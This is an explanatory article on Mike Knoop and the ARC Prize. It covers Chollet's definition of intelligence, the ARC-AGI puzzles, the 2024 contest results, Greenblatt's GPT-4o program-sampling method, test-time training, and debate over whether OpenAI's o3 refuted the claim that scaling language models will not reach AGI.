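# Mike Knoop on Machine Learning Street Talk: the ARC Prize and the claim that scaling language models will not reach AGI

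## The benchmark and the prize, 2019 to June 2024

Mike Knoop is a co-founder of Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. In June 2024 he and François Chollet, a Google researcher and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, launched the ARC Prize, a competition with a first-year prize pool of more than $1 million. Entrants had to write a program to solve a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy but that the AI systems of the day scored badly on. Knoop thought the low scores pointed to a fault in the industry's main strategy. AI companies were then improving their language models chiefly through pretraining scaling, which meant training models with more parameters on more data, using more computing power. Knoop did not believe this would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Language models are built on a type of neural network called the transformer.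 According to the notice for a talk that Knoop and Chollet gave in UCLA's *CS 201* seminar in October 2024, "no amount of scale" would let transformers alone learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

The narrow version of the claim is that scaling pretraining alone will not reach AGI, and the broad version is that systems built on language models will not reach it without fundamentally new ideas. A language model with some extra components around it could refute the broad version without refuting the narrow one.

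Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a podcast of long interviews on AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Tim Scarfe runs it, and Keith Duggar appears regularly. The show took a close interest in the ARC puzzles and had ties to people working on them. Greg Kamradt's *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition* (2024) lists it among the podcasts that the prize's organisers worked with to publicise the competition, and one of its sponsors, Tufa Labs, was trying to solve the benchmark. Knoop is a named guest on one episode, *ARC Prize v2 Launch! (Francois Chollet and Mike Knoop)* (2025), released on 24 March. No 2024 appearance can be confirmed. The show's episode lists from 28 July 2024 to November 2026 name him in no other title, which leaves open only the first weeks after the prize's launch.

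### Skill and intelligence

The puzzles came out of an argument about what intelligence is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticized AI researchers for comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games, and taking a high score as a sign of intelligence. That inference is sound for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability they used to learn it would help them with many other things. A chess program may play well because its programmers wrote their own knowledge into it or gave it as much practice as they could pay for. Chollet wrote that unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" any level of skill. Kamradt's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers.

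Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. He gave the definition a mathematical form, using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the computer programs needed to produce it. Put schematically, each task contributes

*expected value of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)*

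and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a stated range of tasks, with a weight on each for how much the task matters. Priors are the relevant information that the system holds before it starts to learn, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is the extent to which the test goes beyond anything that the system, or the people who built it, could prepare for. Suppose that two programs reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, one after 10 units of relevant information and the other after 1,000. The first earns a hundred times the credit. And if the developers knew the test situations in advance and built the answers in, the difficulty falls towards zero and takes the credit with it, however well the program performs.

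No fixed skill can test intelligence in this sense. Chollet allowed one exception, a task that consists of acquiring new skills over a broad range, and designed his benchmark as such a task.

The definition also settles what Knoop and Chollet mean by AGI. On its website, ARC Prize described AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve open-ended problems. It dismissed the more common definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, as "consensus but wrong". A model that did most office jobs by drawing on vast training data would be AGI under the common definition but might fall well short under Chollet's, so some disputes about whether scaling "works" are disputes about what AGI means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so tightly to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude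 for the puzzles. This objection applies more to the benchmark than to Chollet's definition, which is relative to whatever range of tasks one chooses.

### What a task looks like

Chollet published the benchmark with the 2019 paper as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The organisers later renamed it ARC-AGI, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors. Each task has a few demonstration pairs, usually about three, and one test input, occasionally more. Each pair consists of an input grid and an output grid, both rectangles of up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. An unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to work out the rule from the demonstrations and then build the output grid for the test input, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet originally allowed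 three attempts at each test input, but the prize rules allow two.

One of the tasks in Chollet's paper has a red object that moves towards a blue one. A simplified version might use black grids of five rows and five columns. In the first demonstration, the input has a red cell at the left end of the second row and a blue cell at the right end. In the output, blue has not moved and red is next to it, in the fourth column. A solver might guess that red moves three cells to the right. In the second demonstration, however, red starts in the middle column of the second row, with blue at the bottom of the same column, and moves down two cells to sit just above blue. The rule that fits both is that red moves in a straight line towards blue until they touch. The test input has a red bar two cells long, in the fourth and fifth columns of the fourth row, and a blue cell in the first column of that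 row. Neither demonstration had a bar or a movement to the left. The correct output has the bar in the second and third columns, and an answer that puts it one column off scores nothing.

In Chollet's terms, the demonstrations are the experience and the rule is the new skill. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that "skill acquisition" here means an inference made within a single puzzle, not learning over weeks or months.

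The puzzle does assume some knowledge. A solver must see two adjacent red cells as one object, expect it to keep its shape as it moves, and understand contact. Chollet called such assumptions core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for what children grasp very early. His list covers objects and how they persist and touch; goals; counting and comparing small numbers, up to about ten; and basic geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside a boundary. It leaves out language and facts about the world, so a machine should gain no advantage from being trained on the whole internet. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled what humans know innately, and that his list may not capture it.

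Every task follows a different rule, and the value of the test depends on keeping some of the rules secret. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, described four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Shows the format and the core knowledge that the tasks assume |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Lets researchers measure their own progress |
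| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | Tests commercial models over the internet |
| Private evaluation | 100, harder | Scores the offline competition |

The semi-private set is for testing commercial models. Testing one requires sending the puzzles to the company that runs it, so the puzzles may leak. The private set never leaves the organisers' control.

In 2019, Chollet acknowledged that he had no evidence that success at the puzzles predicts success at anything else, and he called his hopes for an ARC-solving system "highly speculative". He recalled that Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had hoped in 1973 that progress in chess would carry over to other mental abilities, which it did not. He also worried that 1,000 tasks might overlap enough for some unintelligent shortcut to work, and planned to hold public competitions to expose such shortcuts.

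### Before the prize

The winner of the first competition, held in 2020 on the data-science site Kaggle, scored 20% on the private set. It used the crudest form of program synthesis, trying combinations of simple grid operations until one turned all the demonstration inputs into their outputs, then running that combination on the test input. This method needs no learning, but it fails on complicated rules because the number of combinations grows too large to search. Neural networks did far worse. No entry based on deep learning passed 1%, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when simply prompted for answers.

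The Swiss laboratory Lab42 helped run two more contests, each with $100,000 in prizes. Two teams shared first place in 2023 at 30%, according to ARC Prize, and by early 2024 the record was 33% or 34%. Over the same four years, language models advanced from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Chollet and colleagues took the slow progress on ARC as evidence that AI had become more skilled but hardly more general.

Their own data give a reason for caution. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, and all of them used some form of brute-force search. About half of the test was therefore within reach of a method that nobody regards as intelligent, and a rising score could come from better search as easily as from better reasoning. The private set was also small and had not changed since 2019, so every score the organisers reported to an entrant revealed a little about its contents.

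### Knoop's route to the benchmark

Knoop worked on applying language models to business before he came to ARC. According to the show notes for Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, his interest in the models began with a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. He became head of AI at Zapier. Kamradt, who runs a business teaching people to build with AI, first came across Knoop at a talk Knoop gave on how to get a company's staff to use AI.

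In early 2024 Knoop told Kamradt that ARC was the most important unsolved benchmark in AI and that they had to make it "huge". He had already persuaded Chollet to join. Kamradt and Bryan Landers, a designer and developer, joined to run the contest. They modelled it on the Scroll Prize, in which the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had paid outsiders to work on a neglected problem.

Knoop put $1 million of his own money into the prize. His reasons appear in an update that ARC Prize (2024) published on 12 June, the day after the launch. He wanted the public to know how little progress there had been towards AGI, and researchers to start trying new ideas again. The leading laboratories had largely stopped publishing, and a prize that paid only for open solutions would encourage openness. Some critics thought $1 million absurdly small beside the value of AGI, and he replied that a small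 sum could have a large effect if it drew attention. Others said that the puzzles had no practical use, and the reply was that beating ARC-AGI is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. On this view, a low score counts against a system's claim to be AGI, while a high score only removes one objection.

### The rules of 2024

The contest ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024. The grand prize for reaching 85% on the 100 private tasks was $500,000 at the launch, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reported in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. By the autumn the organisers had raised it to $600,000. The rest of the money went to leaderboard places, papers, a second leaderboard, improvements to the benchmark and events.

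Entries ran on Kaggle's machines for at most 12 hours, or about seven minutes per puzzle, using a single P100, a graphics processor that was already eight years old. The computing for a whole run was worth roughly $10. Entries had no internet connection, which kept the private tasks from leaking and ruled out GPT-4, Claude and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers. To collect any money, a team had to put its methods and reproducible code in the public domain. If someone beat the benchmark in secret, the prize would stay open until someone else did so publicly.

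The limit on computing drew the most complaints. ARC Prize defended it by arguing that efficiency is part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, and that a brute-force search could pass if there were no limit. The defence is consistent, but the limit kept the largest language models out of the main contest, so the contest could not test Knoop's claim directly. Within a day of the launch, the organisers opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for systems with internet access. Entrants could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, about a thousand times the Kaggle allowance, and the organisers checked the results against the semi-private set.

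### Scores for machines and people

On the semi-private tasks, GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the launch, scored 5%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released later that June, scored 14%. All three did better on the public evaluation tasks, at 9%, 8% and 21%. The organisers gave each model the same direct prompt and a single attempt, so these scores are for the models unaided, and a programmer might have got higher scores out of them. The best specialised program had scored about 34% on the private set.

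The human baseline was weaker than the launch publicity suggested. The website had presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. A reader pointed out that the published research had tested people only on the training tasks, which are easier, and Knoop took the blame and corrected the error. The 85% came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Chollet and Knoop for the launch, doubted that these workers represent the average person, as *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* records.

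The evidence that people could solve the private tasks came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. In a New York University study published a few months after the launch, each public evaluation task went to ten Mechanical Turk workers, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of the ten found the solution. This is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable without training, but it does not mean that a typical person would solve 99% of them. Knoop conceded in his update that the 85% target was "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered setting it as high as 95% or 100%, and chose a lower figure partly to allow for flaws in the benchmark.

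## Knoop's argument in 2024 and the first replies

Knoop made his case in interviews and talks between June and October 2024, some of them with Chollet, who supplied most of the theory. Put together, his statements come to this:

1. Language models mostly reapply patterns from their training. About two weeks after the launch, Knoop told Sequoia Capital that they do "very high dimensional memorization". They store a huge number of examples and apply them in slightly different settings, but cannot recombine them to handle a task unlike any they have met.
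2. Scale widens the stock of patterns without making the model an efficient learner. In the same interview, Knoop illustrated Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence with games: each program that beat people at chess, Go, poker or Diplomacy had required new algorithms and new data, whereas he could teach his interviewers a new card game in about an hour.
3. Scores on ARC barely moved while other benchmarks saturated. In Patel's *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), the launch-day interview, Knoop recalled that he had expected ARC to go the way of MMLU, a broad academic exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He was shocked to find so little progress.
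4. AGI therefore needs new ideas, and closed research slows them. OpenAI had published no technical details of GPT-4, and Google none of how Gemini handles very long inputs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize* (2024), recorded four weeks after the launch, Knoop pointed out that language models themselves came out of a chain of openly published papers. He estimated that investors had put $20 billion into language-model start-ups in 2023, and perhaps a couple of hundred million into companies trying something else.

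Chollet gave the fullest account of the mechanism in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), a summary of the pair's tour of American universities. He compared a language model to a database of small programs that each map a type of situation to a response. A prompt works like a query that retrieves one or more of these programs. Because the model has a limited number of parameters, it has to build new programs partly from old ones, which lets it generalize a little. Chollet's evidence included the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could solve it for shifts that are common in online examples, but not for unusual ones.

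The stagnation on ARC was weaker evidence than Knoop suggested. He told Sequoia Capital that only one or two in ten of the researchers he asked had heard of the benchmark. Scores on a test that few people work on will rise slowly whatever the state of AI. Knoop told Patel that the prize would soon show whether there were easy ideas that nobody had tried. By October the top score had risen by more than 20 percentage points, but nobody was near 85%, and he called this "fairly strong evidence" that the field was missing something.

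### How much Knoop was claiming

Much of what Knoop said supports only the narrow claim that scaling pretraining alone will not reach AGI. When Sequoia Capital asked for his most contrarian opinion, he answered, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." He thought transformers might already be able to represent long chains of exact deduction, and that the missing piece was either an algorithm to train them to do it or the right program around them. He expected the winning system to use deep learning, possibly with a language model as one component.

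ARC Prize's publicity page *2024 University Tour* (2024) went further, stating that "no amount of scale" would be enough for transformers alone. The word "alone" leaves room for a transformer combined with other components, but the statement rules out every kind of scaling, not just pretraining. The page also said the field was no closer to general intelligence than in 2017.

Knoop came closest to the broad claim in the October talk, when he discussed o1, which OpenAI had released in September and trained to reason at length before answering. He called it the biggest genuine improvement in generalization in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that nothing had changed since 2017. Yet in his view o1 had only moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". He said the missing piece was probably something big, maybe as fundamental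 as deep learning.

Knoop rejected the definition of AGI as a system that can do most economically useful work. He told Sequoia Capital that existing architectures might be within "spitting distance" of that standard, and he did not predict that language models would fail commercially.

### Program synthesis with a guide

Knoop proposed using deep learning to guide program synthesis, because brute-force search has too many combinations to try. A library of 100 grid operations allows 10 billion five-step programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice at each step to the five most promising operations, about 3,000 programs would be left.

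Take the puzzle in which a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A guided system might solve it like this:

1. A neural network parses the grids into objects and registers that only the red one has moved.
2. Drawing on earlier puzzles, it proposes a few operations that seem relevant, such as finding the direction from one object to another, or moving an object until it meets something.
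3. A search procedure assembles these into short programs. The network suggests which partial programs to extend and which to abandon.
4. An ordinary code interpreter runs each finished program on all the demonstrations and rejects any that gets a cell wrong. "Move red three cells to the right" passes the first demonstration and fails the second.
5. The system runs a surviving program on the test input.

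Knoop told Sequoia Capital that the system should generate its library of operations for each puzzle, since a fixed library limits the system to operations its developers foresaw. Chollet compared the division of labour to chess, where a player calculates only the few moves that intuition picks out. Knoop said that people solving an ARC puzzle likewise seem to consider three to five possible rules and check them.

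On The Cognitive Revolution he described another route, searching for new architectures until one developed this ability by itself, as the brain had through evolution. He thought building the system directly would be more efficient. He guessed that a model with 7 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2024, and 10,000 lines of code would be enough to beat ARC. He also had a commercial reason to want such a system. Zapier's customers trusted AI agents only with jobs where a mistake did little harm, and he hoped a method exact enough for ARC would make agents reliable enough for riskier jobs.

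### Risk and regulation

Knoop expected AGI to arrive gradually. He told Sequoia Capital that each system would build on earlier ones, and that society would have time to see what each could do and decide where to allow it. He thought the fear of disaster from superintelligence was theoretical and lacked empirical support, and that rules based on it would rule out good futures too early. In No Priors' *How the ARC Prize is democratizing the race to AGI*, he again argued that regulating AGI before discovering its potential is dangerous.

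Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, challenged this in June in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). He wrote that Knoop opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, because Knoop thought language models would not scale. He said the bill only required companies that spent at least $100 million on a training run to measure the model's dangerous capabilities, and to take safety measures if the model could cause a catastrophe. Testing costs little compared with training, so the bill would have been cheap even if Knoop was right about scaling. It would also have produced the kind of evidence Knoop wanted regulators to wait for.

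Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, worried about Knoop's alternative. He thought a system that solved an ARC puzzle with one cent's worth of computing would probably be too small to hold the understanding of human values he saw in Claude. It was reasonable, in his view, to fear what such a system might do if it could pursue open-ended goals.

### Patel and Labenz

Patel put most of his objections to Chollet, before Knoop joined for the last third of the interview. He doubted that memorizing and reasoning are different in kind. He said that people vary widely on such puzzles, so a low score might mean that a model is early on a continuous scale. He also noted that the models of the day had fewer than a trillion parameters, while the brain has 10 to 30 trillion synapses, and that scores on other benchmarks had risen slowly at first and then quickly approached the maximum. Chollet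 accepted that there is a spectrum and that language models had covered the earliest part of it. He said it was an empirical question whether ARC would follow the other benchmarks.

Patel also cited a Google experiment in which Gemini 1.5 learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet assumed the model had found a suitable template in its training data. This reply is weak because one can explain away any success by supposing a template that nobody has identified.

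The most optimistic people Patel knew agreed that scale alone was not enough. They wanted to add deliberate reasoning to a large pretrained model by using reinforcement learning to reward the chains of thought that led to correct answers. They expected this to be fairly straightforward, while Chollet thought it was "the very hard and unobvious part". Knoop told Sequoia Capital that most AI labs did not privately believe in scale alone. The claim that scale alone would not reach AGI was therefore less controversial than the publicity around the prize suggested, and the main disagreement was over how new the missing ideas had to be. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, was a test of the optimists' plan.

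Patel asked Chollet and Knoop what would change their minds. Chollet said that AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI if a language model scored 80% without training on material meant to anticipate the test. Knoop said that a closed model scoring above 50% would probably lead the organisers to allow more computing power in the contest, but he named no score that would count against his view of scaling.

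Labenz rejected the claim that progress towards AGI had stalled. He had used language models intensively for three years, and found their progress in reasoning and problem-solving incomplete but "ultimately unmistakable". Knoop could reply that Labenz was describing skill, while ARC measures how efficiently a system acquires it. But Labenz also thought the low ARC scores mattered. When he solved the puzzles himself, the rule usually came to him suddenly, in a way he could not explain, and he saw little of this insight in the models. An AI scientist would need such insight to think of hypotheses worth testing. He also thought that if a brute-force system became cheap enough to compete with people, it would hardly matter in practice whether it counted as intelligent.

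### Greenblatt's 50%

The first serious attempt to prove Knoop wrong came within a week of the launch. Greenblatt had begun it a few days before Patel recorded his interview, after a colleague, Buck Shlegeris, said that language models could surely beat the ARC record. It took him about six days. He did no further training of GPT-4o, and his method had four steps:

1. He showed GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and as text. The text listed the connected shapes and, when the input and output grids were the same size, the cells that differed.
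2. He gave it several worked examples of careful reasoning and had it work out the rule and write a Python program to apply it. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle.
3. He picked the 12 most promising programs that still failed, showed GPT-4o what they actually produced, and collected about 3,000 attempts to fix them.
4. He ran the programs on the demonstrations, kept those that got every one right, and submitted the three outputs that they most often gave for the test input.

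This method solved 50% of 100 public evaluation tasks that he had not used to develop it, or 48% with two attempts per puzzle. It solved 72% of the training tasks he had held back, on which people had averaged 85%. Without the revisions in the third step, the score on the evaluation tasks was 37%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, and he estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million programs per puzzle. Vision was a bottleneck as well as reasoning. GPT-4o read the grids poorly, and could not read the colours at all in images larger than 12 by 12 cells.

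Machine Learning Street Talk covered the result in an episode of 18 June, *New "50%" ARC result and current winners interviewed*. The guests were Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI, the team then leading on the private set, and their collaborator Michael Hodel. They explained their method and debated whether training on a large number of specially generated puzzles kept to the "spirit" of Chollet's measure of intelligence. According to a correction in the show notes, Greenblatt had not set a record, because the MindsAI system had scored 54% on the whole public evaluation set. Greenblatt agreed, and said he would not have claimed the state of the art had he known. He appeared on the podcast in July in an episode of more than two hours, *Ryan Greenblatt* (2024).

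Some also worried that GPT-4o had memorized the answers, since the public puzzles are on the code-sharing site GitHub and it had probably seen them in training. But the organisers ran Greenblatt's system on the semi-private tasks and it scored 43%, compared with 42% on the public ones, so memorized answers cannot explain much of the result. Knoop thought it more likely that GPT-4o had learned from ARC-solving programs that people had posted online.

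Both sides said the result supported their view. Greenblatt argued that scoring 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle. He said that choosing among a few thousand programs involves little learning and would achieve nothing if the programs were random, so GPT-4o must have learned something from the demonstrations. "Progress has not stalled," he wrote, and he expected scaling, with suitable tools, to solve ARC. Chollet replied that generating programs and running them to check them is program synthesis, which he had long recommended. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that more training data evidently helps a model write programs that are nearly right, but that the loop around the model was a new idea.

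The result supports the narrow claim, because the same model scored 5% on the semi-private tasks when asked directly for the answer and 43% inside Greenblatt's loop. It counts against the broad claim, because one person built the loop in six days and, as Greenblatt said, it resembled AlphaCode, an earlier system that wrote many programs for each programming problem and filtered them. If running a model's code in a Python interpreter is a new enough idea to prove Knoop right, the broad claim rules out little.

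In October, Knoop objected that Greenblatt's method would need more than 100 million programs per puzzle to reach the 85% target, and that nobody would call such a search intelligent. His estimate assumes that the model stays the same. Greenblatt expected better models to need fewer attempts, and gave a 60% chance that his method would overtake typical online workers if the next generation of models had much better vision.

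### The competition results

Knoop had told Sequoia Capital that a score of 50% was likely before the contest closed, and that 85% would surprise him. According to Chollet and colleagues, 1,430 teams took part and raised the top score on the private set from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI achieved that score but chose not to publish its code, so it could not win a prize. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%, and nobody claimed the grand prize.

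| System | Main method | Hidden set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Test-time training | Private | 55.5% |
| The ARChitects | Test-time training | Private | 53.5% |
| Ekin Akyürek's team | Test-time training | Semi-private | 47.5% |
| Greenblatt | Programs written by GPT-4o | Semi-private | 43% |
| alijs | Brute-force program search | Private | 40% |
| o1-preview | Direct prompt, one attempt | Semi-private | 18% |

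Test-time training was the technique behind the rise. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but in test-time training the system adjusts them for each new puzzle. Developers first train the model on many ARC-like puzzles, often computer-generated. When given a new puzzle, the system creates more examples by varying the few demonstrations. For instance, if it turns the grids of the red-and-blue puzzle on their side, red moves down instead of right, but the rule is the same. The system then trains the model briefly on these examples, and the adjusted model predicts the output grid directly, without writing a program. The system makes a new version of the model for the next puzzle.

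The ARChitects used a model with 8 billion parameters. Two members of the team described their method in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Daniel Franzen & Jan Disselhoff* (2025). They searched systematically through the model's possible outputs and checked the candidates against transformed versions of the puzzle, preferring an answer that stayed the same across them.

No system that predicted grids with a frozen model scored above 11%, so adapting the model to each puzzle made a very large difference. This is good evidence for Knoop's view that the language models of the time lacked a way to learn on the spot. Small models also did well on one old graphics processor, which fit his belief that ideas mattered more than size. But Cole and Osman had been using the technique of adapting to each puzzle in 2023, so the prize did not produce it. The technique also works on an ordinary transformer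 with the ordinary training algorithm, so it is doubtful that it counts as fundamentally new.

The learning was not very efficient either. The teams' models needed far more practice at ARC-like puzzles than any person does, and one public collection available to them had 400,000 puzzles. Chollet had told Patel that training on millions of generated puzzles would defeat the purpose of the benchmark, because some would inevitably resemble the hidden ones. Brute-force search, which involves no learning, still reached 40%.

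Chollet and colleagues nevertheless expected both of the year's main methods to spread. They predicted that every leading AI system would use program synthesis or related search techniques within 12 to 24 months, and that test-time training, which is harder to build into a commercial product, would become popular starting in 2026.

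## OpenAI's o3 and the March 2025 episode

On 20 December, about six weeks after the 2024 contest closed, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and ARC Prize presented the model's results at the event. On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 75.7%. It passed the 85% mark, scoring 87.5%, when OpenAI let it use far more computing power.

Chollet described the test in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI asked for o3 to be tested at two settings. The model made six separate attempts at each puzzle in the smaller run and 1,024 in the larger one, which used about 172 times as much computation. The smaller run stayed within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and took first place there. The larger run could not win the grand prize, which required open code running offline on Kaggle's machines.

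OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize could only estimate the costs. It multiplied the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) by the price per token of a comparable OpenAI model, and twice changed which model it used. Its estimate for the cheaper setting rose from about $20 per puzzle to $200, then fell to $26 in December 2025. Its estimate for the expensive setting is now $4,560, though *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the next benchmark, gives $20,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

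The token counts do not depend on anyone's price list. ARC Prize published them in January 2025, beside those of o1 and of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025):

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 (semi-private) | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 |
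| o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million |

Between the two o3 runs, each doubling of computation added only about one and a half percentage points.

The rise was less sudden than a comparison with GPT-4o's 5% suggests. Knoop's list of OpenAI's scores has GPT-4 at 2% in 2023 and o1 pro, a costlier version of o1, at about 50% in December 2024. Most of the climb came from reasoning models within about three months. ARC-AGI-1 was also becoming less useful as a test for other reasons. Chollet reported that a large combination of low-compute contest entries could now score 81% on the private set.

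OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training tasks, about 300 puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. The contest teams had trained on such puzzles too, so comparing o3 with the contest winners is fair, though comparing it with GPT-4o is less so. It is also unclear whether o3 met the condition Chollet had given Patel in June, a score of 80% without training on material meant to anticipate the test. Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. Even at the expensive setting, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some he considered very easy for people.

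### What a reasoning model adds

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of existing text. A model with only this training, whatever its size, normally starts on the answer to a question straight away. A reasoning model begins as a pretrained model, and its developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. In outline:

1. They give the model problems with answers that a computer can check, for instance in mathematics or programming.
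2. The model writes many chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that chains like the successful ones become more likely.
4. When someone later uses the model, it writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

Developers can therefore also put computing power into reinforcement learning and test-time computation. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 improved with more of either. Users can also sample many answers to one question and take the most common one.

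GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest pretrained model, lacked these additions and did much worse on ARC. ARC Prize (2025) measured it at 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 35%.

### Chollet's conjecture

OpenAI did not publish how o3 worked, and Chollet said he could only speculate. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while a second model rated how promising each one was, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. He regarded each chain as a program written in ordinary language. On this account, o3 was a form of the guided program synthesis that he and Knoop had been recommending. He wrote that it fixed language models' inability to recombine what they had learned.

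He also saw two differences between o3 and what he had proposed. First, a computer can check a Python program by running it on the demonstrations, but only another model can evaluate a chain of thought, and that model may be wrong about unfamiliar problems. Second, he thought o3 depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, rejected the search theory the same day in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He argued that o3 was probably a single model with the same design as o1 but more reinforcement learning, and that the 1,024 samples were independent attempts followed by a majority vote. ARC Prize's figures fit this account well. They work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, a plausible length for one chain of thought, so the expensive run seems to have been the cheap one repeated many more times.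 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Nat McAleese also attributed o3's advantage over o1 to more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero soon weakened Chollet's point about human experts. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without any human-labelled reasoning, and it scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, almost as much as R1, which was trained with such examples. Knoop evidently wrote ARC Prize's analysis of the models, since the writer mentions talking to hundreds of Zapier's customers. He concluded that human labels are unnecessary where a computer can check the answers, but thought they were still needed to make the reasoning work across more domains.

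### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 was a different model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. OpenAI told the organisers that this version had less computing power per question, was tuned for chat and was not trained directly on ARC. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the December score came from the ARC training.

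The medium score is still about ten times GPT-4o's. It also roughly matches the contest winners' scores, which came from systems built specially for ARC, although the released o3 had probably seen some public puzzles on the internet.

### The two claims after o3

These results support the narrow claim that scaling pretraining alone will not reach AGI. Chollet wrote that putting more computation into GPT-4 could not have produced such scores, and GPT-4.5's 10.3% supports his view. Lambert suspected that o3 was built on a larger pretrained model than o1, in which case some of the gain came from pretraining. But size alone had helped GPT-4.5 very little on this test. In the January analysis, Knoop repeated that scaling up pretraining "is not the path" and called o3 the first practical, general system that adapts to problems it has not seen.

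The broad claim, that systems built on language models need fundamentally new ideas, fared worse in the test. OpenAI had built o3 on a language model and used reinforcement learning, chains of thought and majority voting, all familiar techniques. OpenAI wrote in April that more computation improved performance in reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining. If so, the step from o1 to o3 came largely from scaling a different stage of training.

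If Lambert and McAleese are right, the organisers underestimated the method when they saw it at a smaller scale in o1. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) judged that o1 was no departure from the old method of fitting a curve to training data. In December Chollet wrote that "the o series of models" had fixed the problem. Knoop had also objected that a search would need more than 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, but o3 reached that score with 1,024 samples.

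Knoop could answer that reasoning models were the new idea he had been asking for. Chollet took o3 as proof that "architecture is everything". But Patel's optimistic acquaintances had favoured almost exactly this plan in June, six months before OpenAI announced a working version.

### The episode of 24 March 2025

Knoop and Chollet appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk on the day ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 and its 2025 contest. The episode lasts 54 minutes and has twelve chapters. Two of them, about nine minutes in all, cover o3's results, and another six minutes cover the limitations and failures of AI systems. The rest cover changes from ARC-AGI-1, human testing, task design, preventing gaming, measuring intelligence (the longest chapter, at nearly ten minutes), program synthesis and future plans. The references include "The Bitter Lesson", which comes up just before the chapter on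 program synthesis. In that essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human insight.

The chapter list does not separate Knoop's opinions from Chollet's. The details on these subjects come from a post that ARC Prize published the same day, which does not record what either man said on the show. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, credits the post's words to Kamradt.

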